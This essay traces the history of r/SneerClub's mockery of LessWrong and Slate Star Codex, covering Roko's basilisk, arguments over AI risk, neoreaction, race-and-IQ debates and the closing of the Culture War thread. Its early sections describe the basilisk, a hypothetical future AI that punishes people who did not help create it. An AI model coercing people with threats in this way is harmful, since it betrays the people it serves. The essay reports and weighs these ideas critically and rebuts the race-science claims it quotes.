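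Roko's basilisk was useful to critics because it was short and strange, and it combined a leader who censored a forbidden thought with an all-powerful being that punished unbelievers. One r/SneerClub regular, listing the people the forum mocked, added "whichever future AI is reading this to determine my just punishment". A book about neoreaction took its title from the basilisk. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger called it basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or tech geeks generally, but admitted it wasn't clear how seriously LessWrong had taken it. A July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, still brings it up against Yudkowsky's book on AI risk and calls it a "belief" from his website.

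The story also grew because the people who knew most about it were not allowed to discuss it on their own site. RationalWiki became the main source. One of its editors inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong users accepted the argument, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." By June 2014, a post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), had repeated a report that some LessWrong users were trying to erase the evidence a future AI would need to reconstruct them. A month later, *Slate* ran an article on the basilisk that quoted a friend of the writer calling belief in it a "referendum on autism".

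None of these accounts established how many people believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post published after the ban, replies that commenters promptly rejected the argument and that anyone with a few points on the site could publish there. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer, thought only a few users took it very seriously. These are insiders' impressions, not a count, but critics offered little contrary evidence except the ban itself. The idea badly distressed at least one person, but that doesn't show that the community believed it.

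Critics also often overlooked Roko's argument that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, because it might punish people who hadn't given money to AI research. They described the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, in which people should donate to escape punishment. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

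RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* later made a more careful criticism. A copy from 2021 acknowledges that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believed the argument, but adds that they advocated almost all of its premises. That is a fair reason to examine the premises, but it isn't embarrassing by itself, since people can accept most of an argument's steps and still reject the argument because one step fails.

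### AI as religion, and the arguments against AI risk

People who compared LessWrong's ideas to a religion with a heaven could treat the basilisk as its hell. Members of r/SneerClub already called the hope that superintelligence will transform the world "rapture for nerds". In the 2018 thread, someone also mentioned Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher who wanted to resurrect the dead by scientific means. LessWrong readers saw the likeness too. One wrote in the site's 2016 survey that the basilisk was a "Rational Devil" to the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and called it silly and mildly off-putting. A scholarly article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, treats such thought experiments as implicit religion.

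The comparison may help explain why the idea of superintelligence attracts people who have given up religion, but it can't show that the idea is false, because a warning can resemble a religious story and still be true. A LessWrong commenter asked one sceptic for a specific argument against a technological singularity, and wondered whether the sceptic was "simply pattern matching to a cult".

Aaronson had complained that the forum never got as far as such arguments. The fullest version of them appears in a later thread, probably from January 2022, so it is not good evidence of what members were saying before 2019. Someone considering a career in AI safety asked why a member had called work on existential risks charlatanry, and a regular answered at length.

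The regular doubted that the kind of superintelligent AI rationalists feared was possible. Borrowing an argument from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, the regular suggested that human intelligence might be a set of trade-offs rather than a single quantity that engineers can keep raising. A cleverer machine might still lose to humans' numbers and logistics. Its motives might be too complex for it to want to turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a disastrous AI goal. It might also be unable to improve itself repeatedly, or to get the labour and materials it would need to wipe out humanity.

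The regular mainly objected to the numbers rationalists used. Rationalists tend to compare causes by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. If eight billion lives are at stake, a project that lowers the risk by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average. If the true figure is one in ten billion, it saves less than one. The regular said that people were using values that felt right and had no way to derive them from evidence, so the calculation could not show that AI deserved money more than ecology or nuclear disarmament did. Another member was angry at being told that AI was the big issue by people who treated climate change and inequality as minor.

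A more sympathetic participant replied that most rationalists were unsure too. Nobody knew whether intelligence was a matter of trade-offs or what an AI would want, the participant argued, because hardly anyone was studying these questions, and that was a reason to pay experts to do so. This is a good answer to somebody who thinks the risk is negligible, since the regular had no better evidence for a low probability than rationalists had for a high one, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. The trade-offs argument is also weaker than it seems, because a machine could be dangerous without being better than humans at everything. A LessWrong commenter listed engineering, persuasion and genetics research as areas where better thinking would be enough to matter.

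The dismissals that depended on AI being far away look weaker now. The regular wrote that "we're nowhere near" being able to create such things, and another member compared the problem to ensuring fair access to a space elevator, which nobody could build or was trying to build. By late 2026 companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, and their AI agents were carrying out long programming and research tasks, including work on their own successors, so it is much harder now to call AI that improves AI a fantasy. But nobody has found a reliable way to calculate the chance of extinction, and faster progress doesn't settle how to divide money between AI and malaria or show that Yudkowsky's institute was working on the right problems. One critic on the effective altruists' forum recalled complaining in 2016 that none of MIRI's research focused on machine learning, the approach that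 later produced these systems.

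## Why did it turn to Slate Star Codex, neoreaction, and race and IQ?

By 2018 LessWrong was quiet and Slate Star Codex was busy. In that year's thread *Where did this sub come from?*, the graduate student from a working-class family thought r/SneerClub had begun mostly to make fun of Yudkowsky. The student thought its members had recently turned to Slate Star Codex because it had such an active community on Reddit, where r/SneerClub was also based. The former psychology student thought the new target was funnier because Slate Star Codex had much more amateur social science, politics and philosophy than LessWrong, which provided "a lot of fodder".

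The membership was changing too. In 2019 a commenter on Aaronson's blog, who had left r/slatestarcodex in disgust, said that most of the people commenting on r/SneerClub were now refugees from there. The commenter considered the moderators and old guard trolls, but said the refugees criticised Alexander harshly without hating him. Another commenter said that many of the newcomers looked up to Alexander and wanted him on their side. They particularly objected to how his readers discussed race and a movement called neoreaction.

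### Neoreaction and Alexander's answer to it

Neoreaction began on blogs in the late 2000s. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Neoreactionaries think democracy was a mistake and would replace it with a monarch or something like a chief executive. Yarvin argued that universities and the press, which he called the Cathedral, act as an unofficial church that decides what respectable people may believe. He also believes in natural racial hierarchies.

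Alexander wrote two long pieces about the movement in 2013. In the first, he made its case as persuasively as he could, including an argument that prisons are crueller and less effective than either Norway's gentle treatment of prisoners or a quick flogging. The second, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, was a rebuttal, much of it aimed at the neoreactionary blogger Michael Anissimov's claim that modern societies had been getting worse. Anissimov pointed out that recorded crime had risen enormously over a century. Alexander answered that the murder rate had stayed fairly steady, so people were probably reporting more crime. Even segyges, in *The Scott Alexander Email*, a hostile commentary last revised in 2026, accepts that the rebuttal showed Anissimov to be wrong about almost everything.

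Alexander's critics worried about the people he associated with. Neoreactionaries commented on his blog, and his list of recommended blogs included the British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing on race and intelligence white nationalists admire. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer had written about Land, Yarvin and Yudkowsky in *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book she crowdfunded in 2016. She did not claim that Yudkowsky was a neoreactionary. Her title essay compares the three as self-taught thinkers who, in her reading, each tried to reason past conventional opinion and ended up with something monstrous, which in Yudkowsky's case was Roko's basilisk. As literary criticism, the comparison can point out similarities between the three writers, but it does not show that people who read one go on to read the others.

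### Race, IQ and good manners

"Human biodiversity", or HBD, is what supporters call the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. A link post about a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, *human biodiversity part 4 astral codex ten*, calls HBD "a modern iteration of so-called race science".

Black Americans have scored lower on average than white Americans on IQ tests, and the dispute is about why. One pro-HBD blog post argues that because intelligence is highly heritable within populations, we should assume by default that the gap between populations is heritable too. This doesn't follow, because heritability measures how much of the variation within a group, in its environment, is associated with genetic variation. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the mistake with seeds. If a gardener sows one handful of mixed seed in rich soil and another in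 poor soil, genes may explain all the differences in height within each plot even though soil explains the whole difference between the plots. Black and white Americans have grown up with different wealth, schools and treatment, and most geneticists reject the genetic explanation of the gap.

The central charge against r/slatestarcodex was that its civility rules protected white nationalists. The rules asked people to be kind and charitable, and to assume that their opponents had thought the matter through. They allowed a user to argue politely for an all-white state, but calling that user a white nationalist might break them. One longtime reader of the forum wrote on Aaronson's blog that calling such people out could lead to a ban. This reader disliked the sneering on r/SneerClub but moved there anyway, because people there were willing to call out white nationalists.

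Alexander discussed this problem most fully in Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019). His example was a person who wants society to tolerate paedophilia and posts a manifesto under every article about sexual minorities. This person uses no slurs and is as polite as anyone, so a fair moderator has no excuse to delete the posts. Alexander still sided with John Stuart Mill and others who would let everyone speak. He argued that people find it very hard to reason correctly about such subjects, and that for most of history anybody who trusted the consensus would have gone horribly wrong.

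That is a good reason to let people question a consensus, but not every forum has to keep hosting the same question every week. Members of r/SneerClub preferred ridicule, which had drawbacks too. In *Off to see the Wizards*, a thread probably from 2021, someone wanted a standard rebuttal of HBD to give to people new to the idea. A regular advised against relying on citations, because opponents would attack the sources and harden their views. The same regular had found that arguing in one's own words worked slightly better. Somebody else linked to Wikipedia's history of the controversy. Another participant skimmed it, found it unpersuasive, and came away thinking the question was still open.

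### The Culture War thread

Most of the offending comments came from a weekly thread on r/slatestarcodex. Arguments about Donald Trump, gender and race had started to take over the forum, so its moderators confined them to this thread, which other users could ignore. The rest of the forum went back to cognitive science and medicine, but the thread grew to thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of Alexander's blog. Alexander was an honorary moderator, did not own the forum, and admitted that he rarely read the thread.

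The thread's admirers thought it was unlike anything else online. Over three years, participants discussed the socialist cases for and against open borders, carbon taxes in Washington state, and how the medieval Rule of St Benedict compares with modern codes of conduct. One left-wing participant said they had passed on what they learned there to several dozen young activists who had never visited it, and that this had improved the activists' thinking. Others defended the thread while agreeing with most of the criticism. One wrote that it had plenty of "full-time opinionated idiots squabbling" and some openly racist posts, but also conversations they had found nowhere else.

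Alexander denied that it was a right-wing forum, citing his annual reader survey, which asked people whether they took part. Of those who did, 51% placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by nearly two to one. About 14% viewed Trump at least somewhat favourably, compared with 40% of the American public. Seven per cent called themselves alt-right, 13% were against homosexuality, 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi.

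Few people in the right-hand half were ordinary conservatives, and most were libertarians or neoreactionaries. The survey's "neoreactionary" option was for people who wanted to be more like Singapore and cared more about prosperity and stability than democracy, so some may have ticked it without sharing Yarvin's views on race. The low support for Trump is also weak evidence about views on race, since someone can despise Trump and still believe in HBD.

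When somebody challenged him, Alexander also picked ten comments at random and judged four to be neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. That sample is too small. Even if three-quarters of the thread's political comments had come from the right, a random six would have split evenly about one time in eight. Another time, he searched three weeks of threads for mentions of transgender people and found five, none hostile. Five seems very few for a thread of that size, and he may have missed discussions that used other words.

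He suspected that many of the people who complained were San Francisco Bay Area liberals who found it "scarily conservative" because they had never been in a forum with a substantial right-wing presence.

### Why Alexander asked for it to end

Alexander wrote that people had harassed and threatened him for hosting the thread. Strangers called him a Nazi on Twitter. He describes himself as a pro-gay Jew who almost always votes Democrat and lost distant relatives in the Holocaust. When his light-hearted post about mathematics and eating corn became popular on a mathematics subreddit, someone asked whether readers knew it came from a neo-Nazi site, and the discussion turned into an argument about whether anyone should link to him. People found and posted his real name. Others told his friends to drop him, and someone offered money for information that would discredit him. One person called the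 clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient, and tried to get him fired.

Alexander also mentioned a subreddit "devoted to insulting and mocking me personally" and the thread's participants. He said that it had over 2,000 readers and that someone there had declared victory in a post when the thread closed. He didn't name it, but it was almost certainly r/SneerClub. Five days later Aaronson named the forum and gave its size as two thousand. He called Alexander a more central target than himself and said its members had treated the thread as "a gift from heaven". Alexander's description fits r/SneerClub except for its origin, since the founders had set the forum up to mock Yudkowsky.

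Alexander attributed the telephone call and the exposure of his name to "one person" and "some people". He listed r/SneerClub separately, without accusing it of either. He chose not to give links or specifics, to avoid encouraging his attackers, and acknowledged that this made his story harder to prove. So there is no good reason to blame the subreddit for the worst of it. It is fair to say, though, that its members spent years gathering the thread's most offensive comments, few of which Alexander had seen, and attaching them to his name.

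Alexander's main argument against this was that if a twentieth of a very large group behave badly, a critic can fill a page with true stories about them every day and leave readers with a false idea of the rest. He thought taboo opinions might make up 1% of a comment section and still be all that outsiders ever heard about it. He also admitted that his own "bad opinions" and bad judgment had caused some of the hostility, and he was angry with rationalist friends who had joined in calling his readers gross.

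The pressure contributed to what he called a nervous breakdown. Around October 2018 he asked the moderators to move the thread to a forum that did not carry his blog's name, as Aaronson and other friends had advised. One moderator, who taught at a college and had nothing to do with the thread, feared losing his job over it. Those who ran the thread objected that most comments were harmless and that nobody should give in to terrorists. Nine moderators and other interested people voted five to four for the move, which took another three months to arrange.

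Some of the moderators who had opposed the closure then started r/TheMotte, where the main post had 4,243 comments after a week. They took the name from the "motte-and-bailey", a philosopher's term for making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. An archived page from the new forum, *What is this place?*, tells members to stay within the claims they can defend. Alexander advertised the forum as a "final middle-finger" to the people who had killed the old thread. A disappointed reader replied that he was helping the community to grow while giving up any chance of restraining it. In 2022 the forum left Reddit for its own site. Reagle's *Community fission* quotes a moderator who complained that Reddit had become hostile and had removed a comment about what different kinds of parentheses mean, presumably the triple ones that antisemites put around Jewish names.

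### The reader who gave up

The best debate about the Culture War thread followed Aaronson's announcement that he had stopped reading r/SneerClub. In it, an anonymous reader who had discovered Slate Star Codex through one of Alexander's most popular essays, and thought it was amazing, begged people to listen. The reader had argued with racists in the thread for more than two years. The racists "sound so calm and rational", the reader wrote, and then conclude that ethnostates are a good idea. Other users upvoted the racists' comments and downvoted the replies. The reader gave up and began reading r/SneerClub for relief.

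Much of the disagreement with Alexander arose because his survey counted people, while visitors to the thread saw comments. If 51 left-wingers each post once a week and 49 right-wingers each post three times, the forum is 51% left-wing, but about three-quarters of its comments come from the right. Reddit's voting can increase the imbalance, because popular comments appear higher up.

As evidence that this had happened, the reader cited an analysis of Alexander's 2018 survey, in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among frequent commenters. The reader noted that the analysis covered comments on the blog, not the subreddit, which people generally considered further to the right. The reader also linked to a popular defence of white nationalism and a comment urging violence against the left, calling these examples "cherry-picked". Someone else cited a poll in which the forum's members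 came out left of centre on an online political quiz. The reader answered that almost everybody gets that result on the quiz, and that a random comment was a poor test anyway because most comments were trivial. A fair test would take only the comments about race, and neither side had done one.

Aaronson had spent some hours reading the thread because of r/SneerClub. He found appalling comments, but "as often as not" he found people calmly arguing against them or gently mocking them. He didn't know many other places where that still happened. He thought most decent people had sneered at Hitler and later at Trump instead of engaging with them, and that sneering had failed both times. Another commenter objected that the German elites had done worse than sneer at Hitler by allying with him.

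The anonymous reader's answer is persuasive because this reader had written some of the calm rebuttals that Aaronson admired: "I know; I was one of the ones doing so!" The people writing them were outnumbered by opponents who had endless time, and the imbalance grew as liberals found better things to do. Another former participant said it felt like "arguing against a waterfall". A visitor who read the thread for an afternoon would find good answers to racist comments without noticing that the people giving them were leaving.

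The reader objected less to Alexander giving racists a platform than to his calling the thread balanced, which implied that its usual conclusions had won on their merits. The reader compared him to a blogger who praises a site for its open debates between climate scientists and their opponents without mentioning that the site's regulars always side with the opponents.

Aaronson conceded that he hadn't read enough to reconcile the survey with so many people's experience. He wondered whether decent readers had been seeking out whatever would outrage them and scrolling past the rest, as he had done on r/SneerClub. That may explain some of the reports, but it doesn't explain the votes. He also thought the question no longer mattered, because a valuable thread would keep its value under another name, and Alexander was better off without one full of ethnic separatists.

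### Evidence from after 2019

Members of r/SneerClub had long suspected that Slate Star Codex led some readers to the far right. *Off to see the Wizards* was about a study of 44 white nationalists' accounts of how they had come to their beliefs. One had gone from LessWrong to Slate Star Codex and then to Steve Sailer, a blogger who promotes HBD. The member who posted the study admitted that the sample was small and that Slate Star Codex appeared in only one account.

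A single case shows that the route exists but not how common it is, because the study started with people who had already become white nationalists. It left out everyone who read Alexander without becoming one, and anyone who gave up neoreaction because of his rebuttal. The accounts come from a Southern Poverty Law Center page, which gives more support to the worry about HBD. One white nationalist recommended "race realism", another name for HBD, as the best way to recruit people who think of themselves as objective. Another wrote that "once I came across race realism it was over".

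The *New York Times* made a similar connection in February 2021. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed, in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but judged the benefit worth the risk. In the MetaFilter thread *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), a former reader described a different route, from delight at such well-informed people, to politely standing up for basic decency, to concluding that talking to some people is useless.

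The newspaper reported that Alexander "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and in another noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, and that the article falsely implied he agreed about race. The interviewer in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* later challenged the reporter over the same passage. Alexander was right that the two posts together did not establish what he believed.

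Stronger evidence appeared within days, when someone who had corresponded with Alexander published an email he had apparently sent in February 2014. The writer said HBD was "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct" and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. He called neoreactionary writing a "vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". He thought it would be stupid to become a neoreactionary, but said the best way to spread the movement's good ideas was to praise them while criticising its bad ones. Alexander declined to comment when Thorstad asked him whether the email was genuine, and Thorstad found no denial from anyone.

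segyges reads the email as proof that Alexander attacked neoreaction in public in order to promote it. This is half right. If the email is genuine, he did hope that his criticism would spread some of the movement's ideas, and he took HBD more seriously than he let his readers know. But he also wrote that he wanted neoreactionaries to drop monarchy, feudalism and traditional gender roles, which is much of what his rebuttal had argued. Some of segyges's other readings are very strained. The email mentions in passing Yarvin's theory that poetry declined when universities expanded, and segyges suggests that Alexander blamed Black students, whom the quoted passage never mentions.

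Members of r/SneerClub who suspected in 2018 that Alexander privately sympathised with HBD could not have cited the email, so they were relying on his published writing and his choice of links. Their suspicion seems to have been largely right. He came close to saying so himself in 2019, when he listed possible genetic differences between races among the thread's "less outrageous ideas" and wrote that he sometimes sympathised with some of the points its participants made.
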